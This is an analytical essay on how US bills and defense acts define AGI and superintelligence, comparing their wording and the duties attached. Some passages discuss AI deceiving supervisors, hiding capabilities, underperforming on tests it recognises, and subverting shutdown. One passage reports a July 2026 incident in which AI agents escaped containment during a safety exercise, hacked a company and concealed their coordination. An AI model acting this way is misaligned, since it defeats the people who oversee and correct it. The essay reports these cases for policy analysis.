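Mike Rounds was one of the four senators whose 2024 roadmap left the definition of AGI to Senate committees. On July 31, 2025, he proposed his own definition in *S. 2604*, a bill that would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. He defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

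This definition is easier to meet than the one in the FUTURE of AI Act of 2017. Rounds dropped the words "notional future", so a system that already exists could qualify. He also dropped the emotional and social behaviors, and the word "most" lets a system fail at some tasks. Neither definition specifies which humans to compare the system with.

The word "potential" could cause the most trouble because it can be read in two ways. It might refer to abilities that a system already has but nobody has brought out yet, which testers could look for by giving it better tools or instructions. It might also refer to what the system could become after more training, in which case almost any large model might count. A loose definition does little harm when a committee is using it to plan ahead, but if a law banned AGI, developers and prosecutors would fight over what "potential" meant.

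The exclusion of narrow AI adds little, since a narrow system already fails the requirement to match people at most cognitive tasks.

### From the Rounds bill to section 1535

*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the defense bill used the same definition. The enacted text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), does not include it. Congress also renamed the committee and rewrote its duties.

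| Subject | Rounds bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Policy for future systems | Absent | Covers systems that "approach or achieve" AGI |
| Forecast | Technologies that "would support achievement of" AGI | Technologies that "could enable" AGI |
| Adversaries' progress | Toward AGI | In using AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
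| Military effects | Of AGI | Of "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Strategy for adoption | Of AGI | Of "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Threats | Adversaries' use of AGI | Adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Defined terms | AGI and "innovation ecosystem" | AI and "innovation ecosystem" |

Four of the six duties still refer to AGI. In the other two, on military effects and adoption, Congress replaced the term with "advanced or general purpose" AI. General-purpose AI usually means a model that can do many different tasks, whether or not it does them as well as people. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether a chatbot is an AGI before studying what happens when a headquarters uses it to plan operations.

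The terms "general purpose" and "AGI" are easy to confuse. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes both of these duties as covering advanced AI and AGI, though neither mentions AGI. If lawyers who specialize in AI can read "general purpose" as AGI, the generals on the committee may too.

The rewrite also changed what the strategy was to cover. The Rounds bill called for an account of how the Pentagon could pay for adopting AGI, perhaps with purchase commitments or loan guarantees. The enacted section drops those suggestions and calls only for broad estimates of funding, staff and infrastructure. It adds guardrails to keep people making decisions where appropriate, and an assessment of whether commanders could override an AI system. The Rounds bill mentioned only "ethical and policy guardrails".

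### Forecasting something undefined

The committee's policy must cover AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. Officials can't easily decide whether a system approaches AGI without knowing where AGI begins or how to measure how close a system is to it. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but an official could still say that both were approaching AGI, or only GPT-5, or neither.

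The word "existing" is ambiguous in much the same way as "future" in the 2017 bill. If it means existing when the act became law, the policy covers stronger models released in 2026. If it means existing whenever someone consults the policy, the policy stops covering a system as soon as its developer finishes it. Congress probably just wanted the Pentagon to plan for systems it did not yet have.

Section 1535 uses the term AGI four times without defining it. It does define "artificial intelligence", using the five-part definition in the 2018 defense act. It also gives a 34-word definition of "innovation ecosystem", a phrase it uses once, to describe which innovation centers may send representatives to the committee.

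Commentators have had to supply their own definitions of AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's, under which AGI can match or exceed people's cognitive abilities "across any task". Kraus described AGI as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. A system that could do most office work but failed at a few unusual puzzles might be an AGI under Kraus's definition but not IBM's. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarized section 1535 without mentioning AGI.

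A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. If the committee reports that AGI is likely by 2030, one member might mean a system that can pass any written exam, while another might mean one that can run a weapons laboratory without supervision. Both could sign the report, and in 2030 Congress would not know whether the forecast had come true.

The duty to assess adversaries raises a similar problem. One Chinese company might call its work AGI to attract investors, while another calls an equally capable system an industrial assistant. Officials who look for the "pursuit" of AGI by name would count only the first company.

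The committee can solve much of this itself by writing a definition into its report. It could also forecast when AI systems will gain particular abilities, such as planning and carrying out a cyberattack without human help. Commanders would find this more useful than a date for AGI, because they could prepare a defense against a specific kind of attack.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the definition out of the statute. Section 1533 makes a similar choice: it requires the Pentagon to develop a way of assessing its AI models but sets no performance thresholds. Basumallik and colleagues find this somewhat understandable, since standards in legislation can quickly become outdated and then be hard to change, but they wanted more guidance on some of the section's undefined terms. For AGI, Congress could have kept the Rounds definition as a starting point and let the committee revise it,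 as the 2017 bill would have done.

The missing definition has little legal effect. Three of the four duties that mention AGI use it only as an example of a wider category, so the committee must study the strongest systems whatever they are called. AGI limits the scope only of the duty to forecast technologies that could enable it, though the committee may add any technology it considers appropriate. Section 1535 imposes no duty on AI companies. If the committee ignored AGI, members of Congress could complain and demand briefings, but nobody would be fined.

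### Section 6601 and the list Congress left out

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. The director's work includes finding vulnerabilities in "advanced artificial intelligence technologies" and identifying parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary catch up. Companies and researchers may help voluntarily.

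Section 6601 does not explain what makes an AI technology "advanced". It probably derives from the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Both texts use the phrase "technology theft". Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues introduced the bipartisan bill in June 2025, and Senator Todd Young, a sponsor of the 2017 bill that defined AGI, introduced a Senate version that November. According to *S 3202 Introduced* (Coyle, 2026), the Senate version would have required the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on vulnerabilities in "covered" AI technologies.

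The House bill defines a covered technology as advanced AI with "critical capabilities", and the director decides which AI that includes. AI qualifies if it would pose a "grave national security threat" to the country in the hands of hostile actors, whether a company or the government built it. The bill gives the example of systems that "match or exceed human expert performance" in six areas.

The areas are cyber offense, persuasion, self-improvement, model autonomy, research and development, and a combined category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. The comparison with an expert works best for cyber offense, because testers can give a person and a machine the same network to break into. With biological weapons, a system might answer questions better than a virologist but be unable to help a novice whose experiment keeps failing. The bill does not specify which kind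 of expertise counts, so an expert in persuasion could be a trial lawyer, a fundraiser or a con artist.

The comparison works less well for autonomy and self-improvement. No human is an expert in "model autonomy", though testers could check whether a system can work unsupervised for as long as a skilled professional. For self-improvement, the closest match would be an engineer who improves AI models, since people cannot rewrite their own brains. Research and development poses a different problem because it is so broad that a system might outdo experts in designing batteries without being especially dangerous if stolen.

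These uncertainties would not stop the director from deciding, because "such as" makes the listed capabilities only examples. The NSA could cover a system that falls short of experts if thousands of copies working together would still be a grave threat, and it could leave out one that beats experts. Much would depend on who was likely to steal the model. A model no better than those Chinese laboratories already have would give Beijing little, but it could help a terrorist group a great deal.

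This definition would sort systems quite differently from Rounds's. The NSA could cover a program that outdoes the best hackers but can do nothing else, which would be nowhere near AGI. A system as good as an average adult at most cognitive tasks could be an AGI under the Rounds bill but have no ability that would make its theft a grave threat. The House bill's approach makes more sense for deciding what to guard.

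Its weakness is that a developer could not tell in advance whether the NSA would consider its model covered. That matters little for security advice but would matter a great deal for a licence requirement or an export ban.

Congress could leave "advanced" undefined because the NSA can publish security advice without specifying exactly which systems it covers, and a company with a less capable model loses nothing by reading it. Congress may have dropped the list for the same reason.

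### The list returns as a definition of AGI

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed adding AGI to the House's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines AGI as AI systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". It lists the same six domains as the House security bill, in the same order and almost the same words.

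In the security bill, the capability list illustrated which systems the NSA might consider dangerous, whereas in Harrigan's amendment it is part of the test for whether a system is an AGI, and no official has to find a threat first. The amendment leaves open whether a system must match experts in all six areas. "Including" usually introduces examples, so a system that beat experts in law, medicine and engineering but was poor at persuasion might qualify. On a stricter reading, the "wide variety" has to include every area named.

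Either way, Harrigan's standard is higher than Rounds's in one respect, because a system that only matched ordinary people would not meet it. Harrigan also required actual performance instead of "potential". These changes would help testers, although they would still have to choose the experts and the tasks.

The amendment would have the Pentagon write further definitions of "tiers" of AGI for its own use. These would emphasize the abilities that matter most for national security, including "strategic deception" in place of persuasion. The tiers would inform what intelligence agencies look for and what the Pentagon buys, so they would have more practical effect than the undefined term in section 1535. They also suit a technology that improves gradually, because officials could respond to one level without declaring that AGI had arrived.

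Under the amendment, the Pentagon would also assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure" project of its own to develop AGI or other highly advanced AI. This resembles the Manhattan Project-style program that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to Congress in 2024, though Harrigan asked for a study first.

The amendment has a small drafting problem. It would insert a new subsection into section 238 of the 2018 defense act and move the definition of AI from subsection (g) to subsection (h), but it does not update section 1535's reference to subsection (g). A court could work out what Congress meant, but the outdated reference is awkward because the amendment is meant partly to clarify terms.

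It is unclear whether Harrigan's wording went any further. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities but does not mention AGI. A short news summary could easily have omitted the amendment, so this is weak evidence that the House left it out. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* mentions agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, but not AGI.

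By mid-November 2026 there was still no defense act for 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final text when it returned from the elections. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defense budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

### The committee so far

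The 2026 act gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part.

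In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents competition with China as his main concern. Axios (2026) quotes his remark that AI "may soon match or surpass human performance across various tasks", including AI research. "Various tasks" is a much lower bar than "most cognitive tasks", and a system could meet it without being an AGI under Rounds's definition.

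Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met. They point out that the Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the act does not require it to announce the committee's creation or meetings. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a working definition of AGI for the committee since then.

The committee has no budget or staff of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the harder disagreements. The meaning of AGI would be easy to put off. The committee will continue until December 31, 2027, so it could still agree on a definition after reporting, but Congress set no further deadline for doing so.

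The act gives a committee seat to the chief digital and AI officer, whose office became the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said only the name had changed. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If the committee follows that usage in January, it will need to tell Congress whether "super intelligence" means something beyond AGI or the software the Pentagon already has.

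## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: a three-part test for superintelligence and a compute line for everything else

The defense act for 2026 names AGI without defining it. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) three months earlier. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence at length, but a company's duties under it depend on how much computing power the company used to train a system.

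*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025) describes a Department of Energy program to track AI risks to national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The bill's definition of superintelligence specifies what the department is to watch for in that program.

### Three characteristics, all required

To count as artificial superintelligence under the U.S. Senate bill, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them. The characteristics concern autonomy, performance compared with people, and self-modification.

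To meet the autonomy requirement, the AI must enable a device or software to work effectively on its own for "long stretches of time in open-ended environments" and toward "broad objectives". The bill gives no number of hours. An AI agent that spends a weekend repairing a company's software has worked for a long time by a programmer's standards, but running the company would take years. The software is also a more closed environment than a market with customers and competitors. An official could measure how long a system works before it needs help, but would still have to decide how long is enough.

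The performance part of the test requires the AI to enable the device or software to "match or exceed" people across "most domains or tasks". A system therefore only needs to reach human level, which is what most people mean by AGI. The standard is close to the one in Senator Rounds's AGI bill, which refers to "most cognitive tasks". It is lower than the level in S. 2938's own opening section, which describes AI as advancing toward human-level capabilities in "virtually all domains". A system could meet the performance part of the superintelligence test before it reached the human level that the bill describes two pages earlier, which the drafters probably did not intend.

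The phrase "domains or tasks" is also a problem, because counting domains can give a different result from counting tasks. A system might do most of the tasks in a law office, since many are routine, and still be a poor lawyer because it fails at the hard ones. If the same were true in medicine and engineering, it would match people at most tasks but in few domains. The word "or" suggests that either count is enough. The bill says the domains or tasks include those related to "decisionmaking, learning, and adaptive behaviors". A system that knows a great deal but retains nothing new after training could fall short on learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that weakness in GPT-5.

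The self-modification requirement has the loosest wording. The AI must enable a device or software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". This wording covers systems that might be able to change themselves in ways that might let them escape control, as well as those that clearly can. Any model that writes good software could arguably meet this requirement, since AI models are software. A developer who wanted to prove that a model doesn't meet it would have to rule out every plausible way of escaping.

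There was a reason to hedge the superintelligence definition, because a system should be classified before it escapes. But the same bill defines two clearer terms that the definition doesn't use. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that changes its safety constraints without authorization or subverts a shutdown mechanism. "Scheming behavior" covers a system that deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Testers can look for such behavior by giving a system the opportunity and watching what it does. Parts of the loss-of-control definition are much too broad, though. It includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user wanted 200.

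Because the bill requires all three characteristics, its definition leaves out some systems that Bostrom's would include. An AI might answer questions in nearly every field far better than any human expert but be unable to act on its own or alter itself. It would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but not under S. 2938 unless someone could easily give it the missing abilities.

### "Can easily be modified"

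Suppose a laboratory released such a question-answering model, and a programmer spent an afternoon writing software that let it run commands, check its progress and retrain itself. If the result had all three characteristics, the original model would also count as a superintelligence under the bill, because it was easy to modify. A developer therefore could not avoid the definition by leaving out a simple component. This partly answers whether to judge a model alone or together with its tools. The phrase "enable a device or software" also helps, because it points to what a product can do with the AI inside it.

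The bill does not specify for whom the modification must be easy. A developer with thousands of chips and the original training data can make changes in a week that a customer could never make. The drafters could have limited the money or computing power a modification may require. Without such a limit, two officials who agree about everything a system does today could still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

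### Danger as part of the definition

The self-modification requirement ends with the words "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". They could merely express Congress's belief that any system with such abilities is dangerous. They could also be a further condition, so that a system that poses no such risk is not a superintelligence, however capable it is.

A court might well choose the second reading, since the first gives the words no legal effect. A developer could then admit that its system outperforms people at nearly everything and can redesign itself, but argue that good safeguards keep the risk low. Officials would have to assess the system's safety before they knew whether it belonged in the category. The word "unprecedented" is even stranger, because if two companies built equally dangerous systems a year apart, the risk from the second would have a precedent.

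The bill's general definition of AI may leave another gap. It closely follows the one in the National AI Initiative Act, which covers technology that works toward "human-defined objectives". Read literally, the definition might exclude a system that had replaced its makers' goals with its own, so that the system could not count as a superintelligence either. A court would probably reject this reading, because the bill's definition of loss of control includes AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend.

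None of this would cause much trouble in a study, because the department could examine a powerful system regardless of its label. It would matter far more in a criminal ban, and the later Sanders–Casar bill reuses some of the wording.

### What triggers the duties

| Term in S. 2938 | How the bill defines it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced artificial intelligence system | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training | Duty to participate in the program, ban on deployment without compliance, daily fine |
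| Artificial superintelligence | The three characteristics | Some of the department's studies and proposals |
| Adverse AI incident | A list that includes loss of control, weaponization by an adversary and scheming | What the department's tests look for |

The developer of an advanced system would have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the program needs, which could include the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy). Anyone who deployed the system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Releasing a model openly counts as deployment, but using it inside the company does not.

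The bill does not require a system to pass any test, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals". A developer who had cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and could warn Congress, but it could not stop the release.

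The compute threshold also applies whether or not a system meets the definition of superintelligence. A company that built a superintelligence using 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations to the department, while a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to build a weak chatbot would have to hand over its weights if the Secretary asked for them.

The threshold is still much easier to apply, though it has its own uncertainties. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the law by switching to a different kind of arithmetic. But the bill defines an AI system as a "particular model, program, or tool", so a program that combined two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, might exceed the threshold even though neither model did.

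Three of the department's tasks concern superintelligence. The department would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. It would also evaluate whether the systems it had tested could "approach" superintelligence. This evaluation would be part of a plan for permanent federal oversight, which the department would have to produce within 360 days and update every year. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization".

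The department could not nationalize anything itself, but the definition could affect when it proposed nationalization. An official who read "match" literally would start preparing those proposals when AI was about to equal ordinary people, while one who had Bostrom's definition in mind might wait years longer.

### How the threshold could change

The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system" by rule, but it would take effect only after the Secretary had submitted it to Congress and a joint resolution approving it had become law. The resolution would have to pass both houses and get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Agency rules usually take effect unless Congress votes them down.

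Biometric Update suggests the drafters included this procedure because compute is only a rough guide to what a system can do. The bill reflects this problem when it directs the department to plan for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

The procedure adds little, because Congress can already amend a statute at any time, and the bill sets no deadline for voting on the Secretary's proposal and no limit on debate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority of senators could keep an outdated threshold in place for years. The main benefit is that experts at the department would write the new definition, giving Congress a finished text to vote on.

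A good argument for making change this hard is that the definition determines which companies must hand over their most valuable property, and Congress may not want the official who receives that property to decide who must provide it. As written, the bill would let the Secretary propose replacing the compute threshold with something quite different, such as a list of dangerous abilities. A compromise would let the Secretary adjust the number within limits but leave any other change to Congress. The superintelligence definition has no procedure for the Secretary to propose changes, so Congress would have to amend it through ordinary legislation.

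### Responses to the bill

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a MIRI researcher called the bill "an exciting step". The researcher liked the requirement to disclose information before deployment and took the mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators were serious about superintelligence, but acknowledged that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

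The researcher wanted the department's plan to cover how the United States could be confident that other countries were also preventing or managing superintelligence, probably through international agreements. The researcher also wanted disclosure before a company starts training a system and before it uses the system internally, since a superintelligence could be dangerous before its release.

The bill may cover training somewhat more than MIRI acknowledges. Its definition of a developer includes a person who takes "steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, and the Secretary can request information from any developer, even one that hasn't deployed anything. But an advanced system is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that no such system exists until the run passes that threshold. The bill also doesn't require developers to announce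 their training runs. The department would have to find out about a run before it could request information, so the researcher's criticism mostly holds.

Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has argued more generally that testing before deployment is "not enough", according to Biometric Update. He also wants developers to report harmful events after release. S. 2938 defines an "adverse AI incident" but doesn't require anyone to report one. The department would only estimate how likely such incidents are.

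Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects from the other direction. It notes that the bill provides no new funding, and it calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill gives some support for this prediction, since the department's plan must recommend standards and licensing requirements, but the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

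The bill has no delayed effective date, but the department would have 90 days to set up the program. Until the program was running, a developer could not participate in it, and it would be unclear whether the developer could lawfully release an advanced system.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee included the testing program in a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which also covers copyright, children's safety, product liability and data centers.

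The first outline, from December 2025, would have gone further than S. 2938 by imposing a duty tied to AGI. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Blackburn's office lists AGI among the terms to be defined and describes annual progress reports from certain companies "pursuing artificial general intelligence development". The duty depended on what a company was trying to build, so officials would not have needed to decide whether any company had achieved AGI. But a company could have tried to avoid reporting by calling its goal something else.

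The full text of Blackburn's draft, released on March 18, 2026, no longer contained the reporting duty, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft's general definitions do not include AGI, and her office's summary mentions no reports on AGI. The draft keeps the Energy Department's program, the duty to participate, and the ban on deployment without compliance. It also repeats S. 2938's instructions for the oversight plan, including the assessment of whether systems could "approach artificial superintelligence".

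In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticizes the program on grounds that apply equally to S. 2938. The foundation sees no need for a second testing program because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models by agreement with their developers. It also objects to giving the Energy Department model weights, which are worth billions of dollars and fit on a thumb drive. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

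The security objection is strong, though the Secretary would not have to request the weights. The department could run many of its tests through the same kind of connection customers use. The case for choosing the Energy Department is that it already does national security research and, as Biometric Update notes, runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

Daniel Colson, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, praised Blackburn for strengthening the department's ability to test for strategic risks. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, he describes superintelligence as systems that "drastically exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities along all dimensions". Hawley and Blumenthal's definition only requires a system to match people across most domains or tasks. If supporters share Colson's definition, they expect the department to watch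 for something much further off than the bill describes.

### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, according to the U.S. Senate's record. The *S. 2938* page on Legisletter, an unofficial tracker, lists no later action.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world a hoax.

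By then, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was discussing a different bill with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) also describes a power to block models, which S. 2938 lacks. This bill might not need a definition of superintelligence, although the negotiators would have to define "reasonable".

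Hawley has also introduced a bill that doesn't use a compute threshold. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill, from autumn 2026, which would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack. A prosecutor would have to prove what the agent could do and what the developer knew or had reason to know, but not how much compute was used to train the agent.

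S. 2938 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, which looks unlikely. In a November 19 letter about the Democrats' choice of a Senate leader, John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested that Congress consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself, to keep AI from advancing beyond human control. Hawley and Blumenthal made a similar ability one of three requirements for superintelligence, but Hickenlooper would consider banning it even if the other two were not met.

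## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence mostly determines what the Department of Energy studies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used similar wording in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would send people to prison for building a superintelligence. They announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and changed the definition before introducing it on September 23.

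Sanders is an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The new ban would be permanent, while his data center bill from March, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), only quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

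### What changed in three weeks

On September 3, Sanders and Casar defined artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". In their September 23 press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, they instead described an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's text covers "most domains or tasks".

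Without the word "match", the definition no longer covers AGI in the usual sense, a system about as good as people. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have quoted him as evidence that Astra was illegal under the first wording. His remark would be much weaker evidence under the second, unless he meant AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

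The change from "a broad range" to "most" also narrows the ban. A system that equals people at translation, programming, tax law, chess and reading X-rays covers a broad range, but those may be a small share of everything people do with their minds. The first wording could have banned chatbots that millions of people already used. Applying "most" requires someone to list and count the domains. A model that is excellent at medicine and poor at everything else might or might not meet the definition, depending on whether the list treats medicine as one domain or as forty specialties.

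Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with, and this could matter more than the change of verb. A system that matches the median adult needs to improve only slightly to exceed them, but far more to match a leading expert. Few adults can draft a contract or explain a blood test, so existing models may already exceed the average person in many domains. In the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, software developer Ganglani (2026) argues that no AI on the market meets the definition, because even the best models fail at tasks a competent intern can do. But a system can fail at many such tasks and still exceed people at most of them.

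The sponsors have also described their target in terms of control. Axios quotes Sanders's post on X about "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate "independently beyond our control". In remarks published in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes AI so powerful that people cannot control it or turn it off. Because the comparison with human performance leaves control out, a system that outperformed everyone would be illegal even if it always obeyed and shut down when told to.

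### Beside the Hawley–Blumenthal definition

| Part of the definition | S. 2938, 2025 | Sanders–Casar, September 3 | Sanders–Casar, September 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts combine | Three characteristics, all required | Either of two is enough | Either of two is enough |
| Performance | "match or exceed" people | "match or exceed" people | "exceeds" people |
| Breadth | "most domains or tasks" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" in the press release |
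| Long independent work | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Self-modification | Required | Not listed | On a separate list of precursors |
| Systems easy to modify | Included | Included | Not mentioned in the press release |
| Danger to humanity | Part of the self-modification requirement | A separate way to qualify | A separate way to qualify |

Neither bill's definition is simply broader than the other's. A system that can only answer questions, but answers them better than people in most fields, would be a superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill. It would not meet the definition in the U.S. Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, which also requires autonomy and a capacity for self-modification. A system that only equals people, but can work alone for months and rewrite itself to escape control, could meet the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. It would not meet the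 Sanders–Casar comparison of September 23, but it might still count as superintelligence under that bill because of the danger it poses.

The September 23 press release does not mention systems that can "easily be modified". If the bill also omits that phrase, a company could release a model just short of the threshold and leave customers to add the missing software. If the bill keeps it, the company could be responsible for a superintelligence that a customer completed.

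Readers easily miss the difference between matching and exceeding humans, which matters little in a press release but could decide a criminal case. CongressDocket, which summarizes bills, describes the performance part of S. 2938 as "superhuman", although a system that only matches people would satisfy it. The September 3 press release from Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary from the same day uses "match or exceed".

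### The power to destroy or disempower humanity

A system can also qualify as a superintelligence without outperforming people in most domains. On September 3, this second part of the definition covered systems that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", with "overthrowing or undermining" the federal government as the summary's example. The September 23 press release adds the destruction of humanity and drops "undermining". Dropping it was sensible, because a program that spreads convincing lies could undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity. The remaining example is odd, because an AI could overthrow the federal government while people elsewhere kept control of their own countries.

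Nobody can test directly whether a system could destroy humanity, so testers would have to look for the abilities that such an attack might need. They could put the system in a sealed network and see whether it breaks out, ask biologists to judge its plans for a weapon, and check whether it deceives its supervisors. The system might do badly on purpose if it recognized a test. Someone would then have to decide whether these abilities together were "sufficient". Experts who agreed on every test result could still disagree about that, because the answer also depends on how well people can defend themselves. For example, a system able to shut down the power grid might lose that ability when the utilities repair their software, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

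In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, they also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The incident is evidence that AI systems can plan an attack and carry it out against their supervisors' instructions. Disempowering humanity would still take far more than breaking into one company, and the sponsors' summaries give no standard for how much more a system would have to do.

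Ganglani argues that a model able to design a pathogen could meet this part of the definition even if it had little general intelligence. The press release supports his reading, because it refers only to "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". But Stan reports that the system must be able to plan and carry out the destruction itself. A model that could only design a virus for a terrorist to make and release would probably not meet that requirement, though an AI agent that could also order the materials and hire a laboratory would come closer.

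### Precursor characteristics

The bill deals with such a model more directly through its "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include a system's ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Uplift usually means help that lets people do something they could not have done with the books, websites and other tools they already had.

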